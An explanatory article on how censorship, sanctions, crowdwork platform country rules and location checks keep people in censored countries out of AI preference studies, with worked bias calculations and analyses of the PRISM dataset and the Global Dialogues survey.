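# Who answers AI preference studies from censored countries

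## How AI preference studies recruit people, and why censored countries are hard to reach

An AI preference study asks people how AI systems should behave, which of several AI answers they prefer, or what they want from AI. Some of these studies resemble opinion polls, while others have participants read a series of pairs of chatbot replies and pick the better one in each. Companies, universities and non-profit groups run them, and some studies aim to cover dozens of countries.

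The answers are used most directly in training. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect people's choices between replies, train a second program to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model until its replies score well with the predictor. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, trace the "human preferences" in this process to the workers who label data and rank replies. They add that the client or project manager, not the workers, often chooses which values to favour. If nobody from a population is among the people comparing replies, that population has no influence on the predictor.

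Developers also use people's ratings to evaluate finished models, for instance to check whether users in a given country find the answers acceptable. Surveys are used, too, to support claims about what a country, or "the world", wants from AI. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) lists surveys that informed company policy at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and government documents in the United States and Britain. It also reviews 44 papers that reported public surveys about AI, with a median sample of 607 participants. Fourteen of the papers claimed a representative sample, but they used the word inconsistently. Whether 607 people can represent a country depends far more on how they got into the sample than on how many there are.

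Researchers mostly recruit participants online or through face-to-face surveys. Crowdwork platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk post short paid tasks, and registered workers (crowdworkers) choose among them. An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up with a survey company to answer questionnaires. The company usually invites members until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and sex, producing a quota sample. An open website takes answers from anyone who visits, and a company with a popular product can survey its users. In a face-to-face survey, interviewers go to people's homes. This method is slow and expensive, but it is the best suited to a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection.

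### Which countries count as censored

A censored country is one whose government blocks much of the foreign internet and punishes some political speech. The closest thing to an official list comes from Freedom House, an American non-profit that rates internet freedom every year. Its *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) scored 72 countries, home to 89% of the world's internet users, from 0 to 100. The score adds up 21 indicators of obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. A country below 40 points counts as Not Free.

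Twenty-two countries fell below that line. China and Myanmar scored 9, Iran 13, Russia 17 and Vietnam 22. The group also includes Pakistan, Ethiopia, Egypt, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. The 22 countries had roughly 2.7 billion people in 2023, a third of humanity, and a little over half of them lived in China. This probably undercounts the people living under such conditions, because the 72 countries do not include North Korea, Turkmenistan or Afghanistan.

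The newer edition is a worse basis for a world total because it rates only 38 countries. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) explains that Freedom House paused its coverage of the other 34. The only change at the bottom of the table is that Iran has joined China and Myanmar among the worst environments. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports from the same edition that only 9.1% of internet users live in countries rated Free. Many of the other 91% live in countries that were rated Partly Free or not rated this time, so they are not all behind a national firewall.

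Not Free is also not quite the same as censored. The score combines blocked websites with bad infrastructure, surveillance and arrests, and the cut-off is a point on a continuous scale. In 2025 Freedom House tracked six kinds of control, including arrests for posts, network shutdowns and blocked content. It recorded all six in India, which scored 51 and counted as Partly Free, but only three in Thailand, which scored one point below the cut-off and counted as Not Free. So "a third of humanity" is a rough figure, though China, Iran, Russia and Vietnam are censored countries by any sensible definition.

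### Seven places to drop out

An access barrier is anything that keeps a willing person out of a study. A hypothetical example shows how these barriers add up, using the real conditions facing a nurse in Kerman, in south-east Iran, in the spring of 2026. She has used a chatbot and would happily spend twenty minutes telling a researcher what she thinks of it.

A respondent first needs a working connection. According to Freedom House, more than 5.5 billion people have internet access, so roughly a third of the world's population is out of reach even without censorship. Vesteinsson describes two shutdowns in Iran in 2026. The first was near-total and lasted 20 days in January, during mass protests. The second began in February, when the United States and Israel attacked the country, and cut off most of the population for about 88 days. By May, telecommunications companies were selling "Internet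 Pro" packages that reached the global internet, at five times the normal price, to subscribers who consented to surveillance by the authorities. Any online study that collected answers in those months could reach only Iranians with money, privileges or a way around the blackout, which is a serious source of bias for a survey about trust in technology.

If the nurse waits until her connection returns, she still has to reach the study's website, which may be blocked from either side. Her government may filter the site, or the company that runs it may turn away visitors from countries under American sanctions. People usually get around these blocks with a VPN (virtual private network), which routes their traffic through another country. In TechRadar's *From age verification to weakening encryption* (2025), a Freedom House analyst counted 21 countries out of 72 where authorities had tried to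 block VPNs or similar tools within the past five years. According to Vesteinsson, Iran raised the prices of state-backed VPNs during the blackout, and in March 2026 Russian authorities reportedly told internet providers to bar VPN users.

Next she has to register. An open website may require no information from her, but crowdwork platforms have rules about where their workers may live. Prolific, for example, accepts residents of only some countries. If her country is not one of them, she cannot register there even if she wants to.

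If the platform does let her apply, it will probably check her identity and location. Platforms check internet addresses, phone numbers and identity documents because fraudsters open many accounts and lie about where they are. A person in Kerman using a VPN server in Amsterdam looks like one of those fraudsters, so a platform with strict checks will reject her. A platform that checks only the internet address will let her in, but the dataset may then record her as Dutch instead of Iranian.

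Workers also need a way to get paid. Sanctions keep most American companies from sending money to people in Iran, and Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in Russia in March 2022. A worker can get around this if, for example, she has a cousin in Toronto and can use the cousin's bank account, so people with family abroad are more likely to end up in the studies.

The questionnaire may also be in English. A nurse might read English well enough to follow a chatbot's answer about headaches but still struggle to judge which of two long replies about a moral dilemma is more tactful. A Persian translation would help her, though it would help less for someone who mainly reads another language.

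Finally, she has to be willing to risk answering. Freedom House found that people had been jailed or arrested for posting about political, social or religious matters in at least 57 of the 72 countries, which together have 81% of internet users. According to Vesteinsson, the Iranian authorities imprisoned around 50,000 people during the January protests, some of them only for criticising the authorities or supporting the protesters on social media. A consent form that promises anonymity reassures her only as far as she trusts the foreigners who wrote it and the secrecy of her connection. She could also take part but give safe answers instead of honest ones, which is a separate problem from not answering.

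These losses multiply. If 65% of the people who reach each of the seven steps get through it, to use an invented figure, about 5% of the population gets through all seven (0.65^7 ≈ 0.049). The people who get through also resemble each other. Money helps with the connection and the VPN, education helps with the VPN and the language, and relatives abroad help with the payment and perhaps with the courage.

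Which of these steps apply depends on the recruitment route. A domestic online panel in China needs no VPN and can pay in local currency, so it avoids several barriers that would stop the nurse. The last barrier is higher, however, because the Chinese authorities have required real-name registration for internet services since at least 2012. Door-to-door interviews need no internet connection, but in an authoritarian country the interviewer may need official permission, and the respondent has to speak to a stranger who knows their address.

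### How large the error can get

Survey researchers sort these losses by where they occur. Coverage error arises when part of the population cannot enter the sample, like the nurse who has no internet connection or whose country is not on the platform's list. Self-selection error arises when people who choose to take part differ from those who do not, as when only people fascinated by AI click on a link about it. Nonresponse occurs when people the researchers selected or invited do not answer, because they cannot be reached or they refuse. It causes error when nonrespondents differ from respondents.

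The boundary between nonresponse and self-selection is blurry in practice. A Russian who stays away out of fear counts as nonresponse if a panel invited her, and as self-selection if the study was a website open to anyone. The distinction still matters for reading a published study. A panel company can report that 40% of invited members answered, but that figure leaves out people who could never have become members. An open website cannot calculate a response rate because it has no list of invitations.

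One short formula covers all of these, provided that "reached" means everyone who would end up answering if the study approached them, and "not reached" means everyone else. The true average for the population is a blend of the two groups:

true mean = (share reached × mean of the reached) + (share not reached × mean of the not reached)

A survey sees only the mean of the reached. Subtract the true mean from it, and after a line of algebra the error comes out as:

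bias = (share not reached) × (mean of the reached − mean of the not reached)

Whatever the sample size, the bias depends only on how many people a study can't reach and how differently they think from the people it can. There is no bias if the study can reach everyone or if the two groups think alike.

Suppose a survey asks adults in a censored country whether an AI system should refuse to help the police identify protesters. The survey can reach only 5% of adults, and 70% of them say yes. Among the other 95%, only 45% would say yes. A minority of all adults therefore support refusal, at 0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 45 = 46.25%. Even with a perfect random sample of reachable adults, the survey will find about 70% support, which is 0.95 × 25 = 23.75 points too high.

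Readers could not tell this from the published result. With 1,000 respondents, the standard formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, so the researchers would report something like "70%, plus or minus 3". That margin is correct, but it only describes how much the result would vary if they drew another 1,000 people from the same 5%.

A fairer measure is the mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance. The variance comes from chance differences in who is picked. Written as proportions, the bias contributes 0.2375² = 0.0564 and the variance 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002. The total is 0.0566, nearly all of it from bias. A simple random sample of n people from the whole population has no bias, and its variance is 0.4625 × 0.5375 ÷ n, which equals 0.0566 when n is about 4.4. This is the effective sample size, meaning that the thousand interviews are about as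 accurate as interviews with four people chosen at random from the entire country.

Collecting more answers doesn't reduce the bias. With a million respondents, the variance nearly disappears and the margin of error shrinks to a tenth of a point, but the effective sample size is still about four. The larger study therefore looks far more certain, even though it is just as wrong.

The example is deliberately harsh, and a survey with poor reach can still be usable. With one number changed, so that 50% of the reachable say yes against 45% of the rest, the bias falls to 4.75 points. The same 1,000 interviews are then as accurate as a random sample of about 100, which makes a mediocre but usable poll. When the share out of reach is close to 100%, the bias almost equals the difference in opinion between the two groups. The survey cannot measure that difference because it includes only one of the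 groups, so somebody has to find the missing people in some other way and ask them.

### When reweighting helps

Researchers know that their respondents are younger, more urban and more educated than the population. The standard correction is post-stratification, which reweights respondents after the survey so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. If graduates make up 60% of the sample but 12.5% of the country, each graduate's answer counts for less and everyone else's for more. Some studies instead set education quotas before the survey to make the sample itself match the population.

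The same invented country shows when reweighting works and when it fails. Let graduates be one eighth of the adults but 60% of the reachable 5%, and suppose first that only education affects people's answers. Whether or not they are reachable, 90% of graduates and 40% of everyone else say yes. The raw survey result is again 70%. Reweighting gives 0.125 × 90 + 0.875 × 40 = 46.25%, which is exactly the true figure for all adults, even though 95% of them remain out of reach.

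Now suppose that answers depend on whether a person is used to getting past the firewall and reading foreign news, and not on education. Among the reachable, 70% of both graduates and non-graduates say yes. Among the unreachable, 45% of both groups do. The raw result is still 70% and the truth is still 46.25%, but the reweighted result is also 70%, because the weights only shift influence from some unusual people to others who are equally unusual. The weighted sample would match the census on education and still be off by the full 23.75 points.

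The bias left after matching on age and education is the average of the biases within each group, weighted by group size. Matching removes the bias completely only if the reached and unreached people in each group think alike, or if errors in different groups happen to cancel out, which can't be relied on. Matching can also remove part of the bias. If the reachable people in every group are 10 points more favourable than their unreachable peers, reweighting leaves a bias of 9.5 points in the invented country, down from 23.75 but still three times the reported margin.

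Weighting can't correct for a group with no respondents. If the survey reached no rural women over sixty, there are no answers to weight. Uneven weights also make the estimate noisier, which statisticians call the design effect.

Tahaei and colleagues cite two national surveys of attitudes to AI, an American one with 2,000 respondents and an Australian one with 2,019. In both, "nationally representative" meant that the researchers had weighted the sample by demographic traits. Tahaei and colleagues warn that questions that intimidate a marginalised group can drive its members out of a survey, and that weighting does not correct for this. In their example from Britain, where interviewers can knock on any door, two agencies put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and 6%, while their figures for the European majority showed no such gap.

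Weighting by demographics is less reliable in a censored country. Two Iranian nurses of the same age, with the same degree and on the same street, can differ in whether they use a VPN, have a brother in Germany or fear the police, and each of these differences is plausibly related to their views on AI, privacy and the state. A researcher could try to weight on VPN use directly, but would need to know how many people in the whole population use one, and people have good reason to hide it from a census-taker.

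## PRISM and the country rules of crowdwork platforms

Whether someone like the nurse in Kerman can enter an online study often depends on a private company's list of countries. Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, takes adults who verify an account and live in one of 36 countries. Thirty-four of these belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and the other two are Brazil and Croatia. The OECD members missing from the list are Turkey, Lithuania, Colombia and Costa Rica. Freedom House rated none of the 36 countries Not Free in 2025, and Turkey was the only OECD member with that rating.

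According to Prolific's *Participant FAQs*, the company cannot confidently verify identity documents from some countries because of "certain restrictions and regulations", which it does not specify. Lithuania, a free country in the European Union, is also missing, so there is no need to suspect a political motive.

The rule is based on residence, not nationality, so people from an unsupported country can join if they live in a supported one. The nurse can't register, but a cousin living in Toronto could, regardless of which passport the cousin holds.

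Studies from 2025 and 2026 nevertheless report Prolific participants in India, Brazil and Kenya. Brazil is on Prolific's full list of supported countries, although the company's summary mentions only OECD countries and Croatia. India and Kenya are on neither. The most likely explanation is the waitlist described in Prolific's *What is the sign-up waitlist?*. Residents of unsupported countries can join it, and Prolific invites people based on what researchers currently need, after waits ranging from hours to months. A research team that wants 200 Kenyans could therefore prompt Prolific to invite Kenyans. Prolific also fills a special world sample for Global Dialogues, the subject of the next section. Older accounts may also explain some of these participants. In late 2023, Prolific had about 7,000 fluent English speakers in South Africa, which is also missing from the current list.

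The list shows who can register without a special invitation, so the real pool is somewhat wider. This doesn't help the nurse much, because she would still have to prove her identity with an Iranian document.

### Payment, demand and sanctions

Amazon Mechanical Turk was for years the other standard source of crowdworkers. It closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026), but its rules still matter because so many older datasets came from its workers. Its *FAQs* from shortly before the closure state that workers outside the United States could take their earnings as Amazon gift cards, and that only some could send the money to a US bank account instead. These workers also had to fill in a US tax form and pass an automated identity check, and they could not appeal if they failed the check.

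Chávez (2024), in *The Impact of Gift Card Payments on MTurk Workers*, interviewed seven workers and concluded that gift cards made them more dependent on Amazon. A gift card is nearly worthless to a worker in a country where Amazon does not deliver, unless a relative abroad can spend it for them.

Clickworker closes registration in a country when it already has enough workers there or when its clients are unlikely to offer them work. It pays through PayPal, Payoneer and a few similar services, with direct bank transfers only in the United States and the European payments area. It asks people who can't be paid by any of these methods not to register. Basing registration on demand is circular, because if no researcher asks for Vietnamese workers, registration in Vietnam can stay closed, and the next researcher who looks for them finds none. Prolific's waitlist has the same problem.

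Sanctions matter most at Toloka, which has Russian roots. It started in 2014 as an internal data-labelling service at Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, according to East-West Digital News' *Yandex launches world's first crowdsourced data-labeling course on Coursera*. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) described a platform that was still separating from its Russian operations. Companies in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Russia ran it, and Yandex's Dutch arm owned it. Yandex's Russian arm had built a separate platform, Yandex Tasks, for Russian users and clients, and had begun moving the Russian clients to it in December 2023.

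In July 2024 Yandex sold all its Russian assets to Russian investors for around $5 billion, according to The Continent (2024). Toloka stayed with the Dutch company that remained. The Moscow Times' *Arkady Volozh's Second Act* (2026) reports that this company is now called Nebius and that Yandex's former chief executive runs it.

Toloka, a formerly Russian platform, now bars residents of 17 countries and territories, including Russia, Belarus, China, Iran, Cuba, Myanmar and North Korea (*Eligibility and Geographic Restrictions*, 2026). Workers cannot have a payout account in those places either. Toloka applies a similar list to its customers (Toloka, 2025), so a university in Shanghai could not commission a study on the platform even if it found participants in other countries. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, also suspended service in Russia and Belarus in May 2022, and it excludes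 Iran and North Korea, citing American law.

Sanctions and censorship overlap only partly. Vietnam, Pakistan, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey are not on Toloka's list, so the company could in principle recruit a student in Hanoi whom Prolific would turn away. Toloka warns that some unnamed countries face extra checks, so fewer people may get through than one would expect from the list. It also does not take residents of Kenya, Taiwan or Switzerland, because it cannot verify identities or arrange contracts and payments there. A new identity-checking supplier might allow it to accept residents of Kenya within weeks, whereas accepting residents of Iran would require a change in foreign policy.

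Toloka's history also gives people in censored countries a reason to be wary. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that workers on the platform had labelled images and sent in photographs of their own faces for NTechLab and Tevian, two companies that supply facial recognition to Moscow's surveillance system. The workers could often see who had ordered a task but learned little about its purpose. According to the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, the police detained at least 19 people whom Moscow's cameras had identified at gatherings in memory of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. None of this involved surveys about AI, but a Russian who read about it would have good reason to doubt a stranger's promise that her answers will stay anonymous.

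### Why location checks hit censored countries hardest

Platforms check locations to catch fraud. Toloka forbids workers from using a VPN to hide their location, and those who do can lose their account and any pay they are still owed.

A VPN is much weaker evidence of fraud in some countries than in others. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 honest people apply from a country with an open internet and 1,000 from a censored one, and that 50 of the first group and 400 of the second are using a VPN. A filter that rejects all VPN traffic would reject 5% of the honest applicants from the open country and 40% from the censored one. If the censor also blocks the platform's website, the platform loses all the honest applicants from the censored country, because they can't load the registration page without a VPN.

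The 600 people who pass such a filter manage without blocked foreign websites, and they have probably spent less time with foreign chatbots than the 400 who fail. Online samples usually lean towards well-connected people. The filter would have the opposite effect, and a researcher who sees only the final sample cannot tell which effect was stronger.

An undetected VPN can make the nurse look like a Dutch respondent. One such error would barely affect a sample of 1,000 Dutch people, but many international datasets have only a handful of people per country, and in a sample that small a single wrong entry can matter.

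### Who is in PRISM

PRISM is the early model for datasets that collect AI preferences across many countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking Prolific workers in November and December 2023 and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. They wanted feedback from a wider range of people than earlier datasets had included. In one early Anthropic dataset, 28 people, all living in the United States, had supplied more than 80% of the feedback.

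Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and how they thought an AI model should behave. Most of them, 1,396 people, then talked to language models. A participant typed an opening message, received replies from up to four models, and scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. They collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models and linked each conversation to the participant's profile.

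The controversial conversations would be especially valuable from censored countries, because they could show what people there want from a chatbot on subjects their newspapers avoid. But PRISM has almost no participants from these countries.

The headline description is that the participants come from 75 countries and live in 38. (Both figures seem to count "prefer not to say" as a country, since the appendix names only 74 and 37.) For countries that restrict the internet heavily, the appendix gives these numbers:

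| Country or territory | Participants born there | Participants living there |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6 | 0 |
| China | 4 | 0 |
| Hong Kong | 3 | 0 |
| Pakistan | 3 | 0 |
| Vietnam | 2 | 0 |
| Turkey | 2 | 0 |
| Belarus | 1 | 0 |
| Cuba | 1 | 0 |
| Iran, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Ethiopia, Myanmar | 0 | 0 |

These rows add up to 22 people, or 1.5% of the participants, and none reported living in any place in the table. New Zealand, with about five million inhabitants, has 77 residents in the dataset.

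The regional labels obscure this. Of the 50 participants labelled "Middle East", 47 (94%) were born in Israel, though a reader might take the label to mean Iranians, Saudis and Iraqis. The other three must be the two people born in Turkey and the one born in Kuwait, because the appendix lists no other births in the region.

The makeup of Prolific's worker pool explains most of the gaps. Kirk and colleagues recruited wherever the platform had eligible workers, and they capped each country outside the United States and Britain at 100 places so that the biggest workforces would not dominate. But the cap could not add participants from countries where Prolific had few or no eligible workers. Of the 111,572 fluent English speakers in the pool, about two thirds were in the United States or Britain, and 196 were in Asia outside Israel. Every eligible worker in Africa was in South Africa.

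PRISM included emigrants largely by accident. To avoid a sample full of expatriates, Kirk and colleagues recruited only people whose Prolific profiles listed the same country of birth and residence. But when participants answered both questions again in the PRISM survey, 179 of them (12%) named two different countries. Some of the Prolific profiles were probably out of date or wrong. Kirk and colleagues kept these participants in the dataset and reported the discrepancy.

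The number of countries depends heavily on that decision. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but that count is a poor guide to where the answers come from, because 40 of the 74 named countries of birth have no resident in the dataset. The 109 participants born in those 40 countries must practically all be among the 179 people that the screening was supposed to remove. If the screening had worked as intended, PRISM would have had roughly the same number of participants from fewer than half as many countries.

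Participants also had to be fluent in English, and 59% had a university degree. According to the consent form, the task did not work on mobile devices, so participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, which rules out people who go online only by phone. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is skewed towards white, Western and educated people, and that all participants chose to do this task for pay.

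The researchers promised not to collect IP addresses, which was right for privacy, so participants' residence is self-reported and can no longer be checked. Three participants gave Tanzania, Lesotho and Uruguay, where no recruitment had taken place. Someone living in Tehran with an account registered in Amsterdam would have had good reason to write "Netherlands", since she might have lost the account by answering honestly. PRISM has eight participants who reported living in the Netherlands, so one such person would make up an eighth of that group. There is no evidence that this happened, but the zeros in the table show only that no participants said they lived in those countries. A few residents could have reported living elsewhere.

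### What emigrants can tell us

Twenty-two people from censored countries can still help a developer answer some questions, such as whether a chatbot gets Russian schools wrong or lectures people about a custom it has misunderstood. Someone who grew up in Novosibirsk and now lives in Leeds can spot such a mistake, and one person is enough to show that it exists. She may also speak more freely than people still in Russia, although having family there could make her careful.

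PRISM's six Russian-born participants are a poor basis for estimating how many Russians hold an opinion. People who leave a country tend to differ from those who stay, for instance in money and schooling, and in some cases in what they think of the government. PRISM's emigrants are a narrower group still, since they all speak fluent English and do paid tasks on a website. Since leaving, they have also come to read different news and use chatbots without a firewall in the way. Being born in Russia also doesn't mean that someone grew up there, and one of the six could have moved to Canada at the age of two.

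I doubt the error has a predictable direction. Someone who fled political persecution may fear AI surveillance more than the average Russian does, while an engineer who left for a better job may be more enthusiastic about AI.

Four people would be too few even if emigrants perfectly represented people still living in China. If all four participants born in China preferred the franker of two replies, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of such people with that preference would run from about 40% to 100%, so the result would not establish that a majority had it. The lower limit is about 40% because, at that share, four people picked at random would all prefer the franker reply about 2.6% of the time (0.4^4 = 0.0256).

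With a large sample of emigrants, researchers could compare Russians in Berlin with Germans in Berlin, who share the city and its news but grew up in a different country. They could then compare the Russians in Berlin with Russians in Moscow. This second comparison would show how well emigrants represent residents, but it needs respondents in Moscow, whom Prolific does not have. Domestic survey panels can supply residents in some countries, as the later section on China describes.

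### How much the choice of people changes the result

None of this would matter much if everyone liked the same replies. The NeurIPS conference version of *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, reports several tests of whether they do.

PRISM first ranks the 21 models. It treats any two replies to the same opening message as a match, which the reply with the higher score wins. It then uses a random walk between models, which is more likely to move to a model that often beats the current one. Each model's score is the share of time the walk spends there. To keep the comparison fair, the ranking uses 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people who each held equal numbers of the three types of conversation.

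The models' rankings varied with who took part and what they talked about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among those from Africa. Zephyr, an open model, did well on controversial topics but not when people could talk about anything.

The regional groups are too small and unrepresentative for the shifts between them to be read as cultural differences. PRISM assigns people to regions by birthplace. The "Asia" group has at most 60 people, and at least 42 of them live elsewhere, because the dataset has only 18 residents of Japan and South Korea and none of any other country in the group. The "Africa" group has at most 118 people, of whom 91 were born in South Africa.

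Chance could also explain a seven-place fall among 60 people, so the fall may have nothing to do with Asia. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random from the whole dataset, the scores of the top ten models varied so much that the models had no clear order.

A comparison with Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between anonymous models, gives firmer evidence. Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to votes from the site and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while open models such as Zephyr did significantly better. The difference held when they resampled the data 1,000 times. They could not separate its possible causes, because Chatbot Arena's visitors are different people, ask many more questions about programming, and are unpaid.

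The experiment most relevant to missing populations measured what the researchers call welfare, or how well a chosen model suits the people who have to use it. They took a small group from the American or British sample, selected the model it rated highest on average, and then imposed that model on everyone. Some groups were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the national sample. Others were 100 people who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 and over. For each draw, the researchers calculated how highly the rest of the population had rated the selected model and how often people had picked it when they saw it.

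Small groups were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. Groups of similar people tended to choose models that suited outsiders less well. In the American sample, a panel of men made worse choices for the population as a whole than a mixed panel of the same size.

The result for white panels is more troubling. In the American sample, 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the population on average than 100 representative people did, but non-white Americans ended up worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have judged the all-white panel better. Worldwide, a model's average approval could also rise while the model gets worse for people who had no say in it.

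No model was everyone's favorite. Even the best choice for the American sample won only 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others, so more than half of the people who saw it preferred another model.

Kirk and colleagues could measure the loss to non-white Americans left out of a panel only because those people had rated the models too. PRISM has no scores from residents of Vietnam or Iran, so the experiment shows that leaving people out can harm them, but it can't be used to estimate the harm to those residents. I suspect, though PRISM can't confirm it, that their loss is larger than the one inside the United States, because white and non-white Americans share a country and, in this sample, a language and a platform.

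Researchers were still breaking PRISM down by country in 2026, two and a half years after the last conversation. The public files make this easy because they list every participant's country of birth and country of residence. The choice between the two determines whether a censored country appears at all. China is absent from a breakdown by residence, but a breakdown by birth lists it alongside the United States and Britain, although only four participants were born there.

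## Global Dialogues: a world sample filled by region

Global Dialogues is a recurring poll about AI that surveys about 1,000 people in each round. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that wants the public to have more say over AI, launched it publicly at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Like PRISM, Global Dialogues recruits through Prolific, but it reserves places for each part of the world's population. PRISM drew on whatever workers Prolific already had, and none of its participants reported living in China, Russia, Iran or Vietnam.

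The answers reach AI companies and governments. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, lists Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes among the partners that used the answers. On its *Global Dialogues* page, the organisation invites AI labs to submit their own questions or to join as a "committed audience", which promises to take the public's views into account. OpenAI hosted the event where the organisation announced the winners of a competition to build things with the data.

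The answers also go into tests of AI models. Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, calls them "ground truth" for these tests. Some of the tests measure how well a language model predicts the responses of a particular group of people. Errors in the survey would carry over into the tests. If the Iranians in the survey were unusual, a model that correctly predicted ordinary Iranians' responses would score badly.

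The Collective Intelligence Project's review calls the survey "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI and reports six rounds in 2025, with over 10,000 participants from more than 70 countries. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) lists only about 7,500 participants across seven rounds, with 971 to 1,280 people from roughly 55 to 65 countries in each. The review may count people from other consultations, and pooling rounds raises the number of countries.

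### What participants do

Participants answer on Remesh, an online platform for large group discussions. They reply to each question in their own words, then see other people's replies and either say whether they agree with them or pick the better of two. A discussion typically has about ten open questions and takes 15 to 60 minutes, according to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). Nobody can vote on a thousand replies, so Remesh uses an algorithm to predict how widely people would agree with each one. Moderators can also ask multiple-choice questions.

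The United Nations has used the platform, Remesh, for consultations in difficult places, including Yemen, Iraq and Libya. But Global Dialogues depends on Prolific to find participants.

Language is less of a barrier than it was in PRISM, which required fluent English. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) reports that the organisation translates the questions into seven languages and that Remesh translates the replies during the session. Banks does not name the languages. If they were the seven with the most speakers worldwide, they would include Mandarin but not Russian, Vietnamese or Persian.

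### How Prolific fills the places

Prolific's standard representative samples cover only Britain and the United States, according to its *What is my target population*, so the company had to design a new one for this survey. Banks gives the fullest account of the design in a case study written for Prolific's own website.

Prolific first groups countries into regions and gives each region places in proportion to its population. Southeast Asia, for example, has about 8.5% of the world's people, so it gets 85 of 1,000 places.

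Where Prolific has plenty of participants in a region, it also sets targets by sex and country. In regions that are harder to reach, it accepts people from any country in the region, first come, first served. Staff then monitor recruitment, advertise the study again where recruitment is slow, and sometimes message participants directly. They redistribute any places that are still empty.

Prolific also recruited people in countries where it had not worked before. Its ordinary list has 36 countries, so a round of 55 must have included at least 19 from outside that list, and a round of 65 at least 29. Banks does not name them.

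A region can fill its quota this way even if almost no participants come from its largest country. The table below uses the United Nations' regions and population figures for 2023. Prolific may draw some regional boundaries differently.

| Country | UN region | Region's places per 1,000 | Country's proportional share of places | Margin of error with that many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Eastern Asia | 205 | 176 | ±7 points |
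| Russia | Eastern Europe | 35 | 18 | ±23 points |
| Vietnam | Southeast Asia | 85 | 12 | ±28 points |
| Iran | Southern Asia | 250 | 11 | ±30 points |

About 86% of Eastern Asia's population lives in China, but Prolific could fill all 205 of the region's places with people in Japan and South Korea, both on its ordinary list. These two countries have about 2% of the world's population and would then supply 20% of the answers. Poles, Czechs, Hungarians and Slovaks could take all 35 places for Eastern Europe, although half of that region's people live in Russia. In Southern Asia, the absence of 11 Iranians would be hard to notice among 250 participants.

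Country targets, such as 176 people in China, would solve the problem only if Prolific could find, verify and pay enough people in each country. Otherwise, other people would fill the empty places.

None of the published accounts of the survey gives the number of participants from China, Russia, Iran or Vietnam. According to *Global Dialogues Challenge*, the Collective Intelligence Project makes its data open to everyone, so it could easily add a table of respondents by country to each report.

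Even a perfectly proportional round would include only 11 people from Iran, too few to measure opinion there. If they split evenly on a question, the usual margin of error would be about plus or minus 30 points. The survey's design suits questions about the world as a whole, but people also use the data to compare countries, even though a typical round has about 18 participants per country. One winner of the competition, Ganesh Gopalkrishna Hegde, built an "Atlas of AI Sentiment" that maps views of AI in more than 40 countries.

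Findings about regions have a similar weakness. Agnew reports that people in "Arabic-speaking regions" categorically reject the idea of conscious AI, while Southern Europeans are open to it. Arab countries have around 6% of the world's population, so a proportional round would include about 60 people from them. If Prolific filled those places first come, first served, the finding could come mainly from respondents in two or three countries where it recruits easily. Very few might be from Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which Freedom House rates Not Free.

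### Scoring the sample against the world

Hadfield and Konya (2025) developed a measure of how closely a sample matches a population. Hadfield works for the Collective Intelligence Project and Konya for Remesh, according to the documentation for the accompanying software. Both have an interest in the result, though the survey's scores are unflattering.

The Global Representativeness Index, or GRI, compares two sets of shares. For each group *i*, such as the residents of one country, let *p* be the group's share of the sample and *q* its share of the population. Then:

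GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The formula adds up all the differences, whether a group has too many people or too few. It then halves the total because an excess in one group is counted again as a shortfall in others. The score runs from 0, when the sample and the population have no group in common, to 1, when all the shares match.

In an invented world of three countries, A has 50% of the population, B has 30%, and C, which is censored, has 20%. A survey of 1,000 people reaches 500 in A, 480 in B and 20 in C. The sample shares differ from the population shares by 0, 18 and 18 percentage points, so the GRI is 1 − ½ × 0.36 = 0.82. To make the sample proportional, 18% of the respondents would have to come from C instead of B.

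The seven rounds of Global Dialogues had these average scores:

| Groups compared | Mean GRI |
|---|---|
| Sex | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 |
| Region | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.60 |
| Country by sex and age | 0.34 |

Hadfield and Konya rate a score above 0.8 as excellent and one below 0.4 as poor. The Collective Intelligence Project's later scorecard adds an eighth round, with 904 participants. That round scored 0.58 by country. Its score by country, sex and age was 0.30, the lowest of any round so far.

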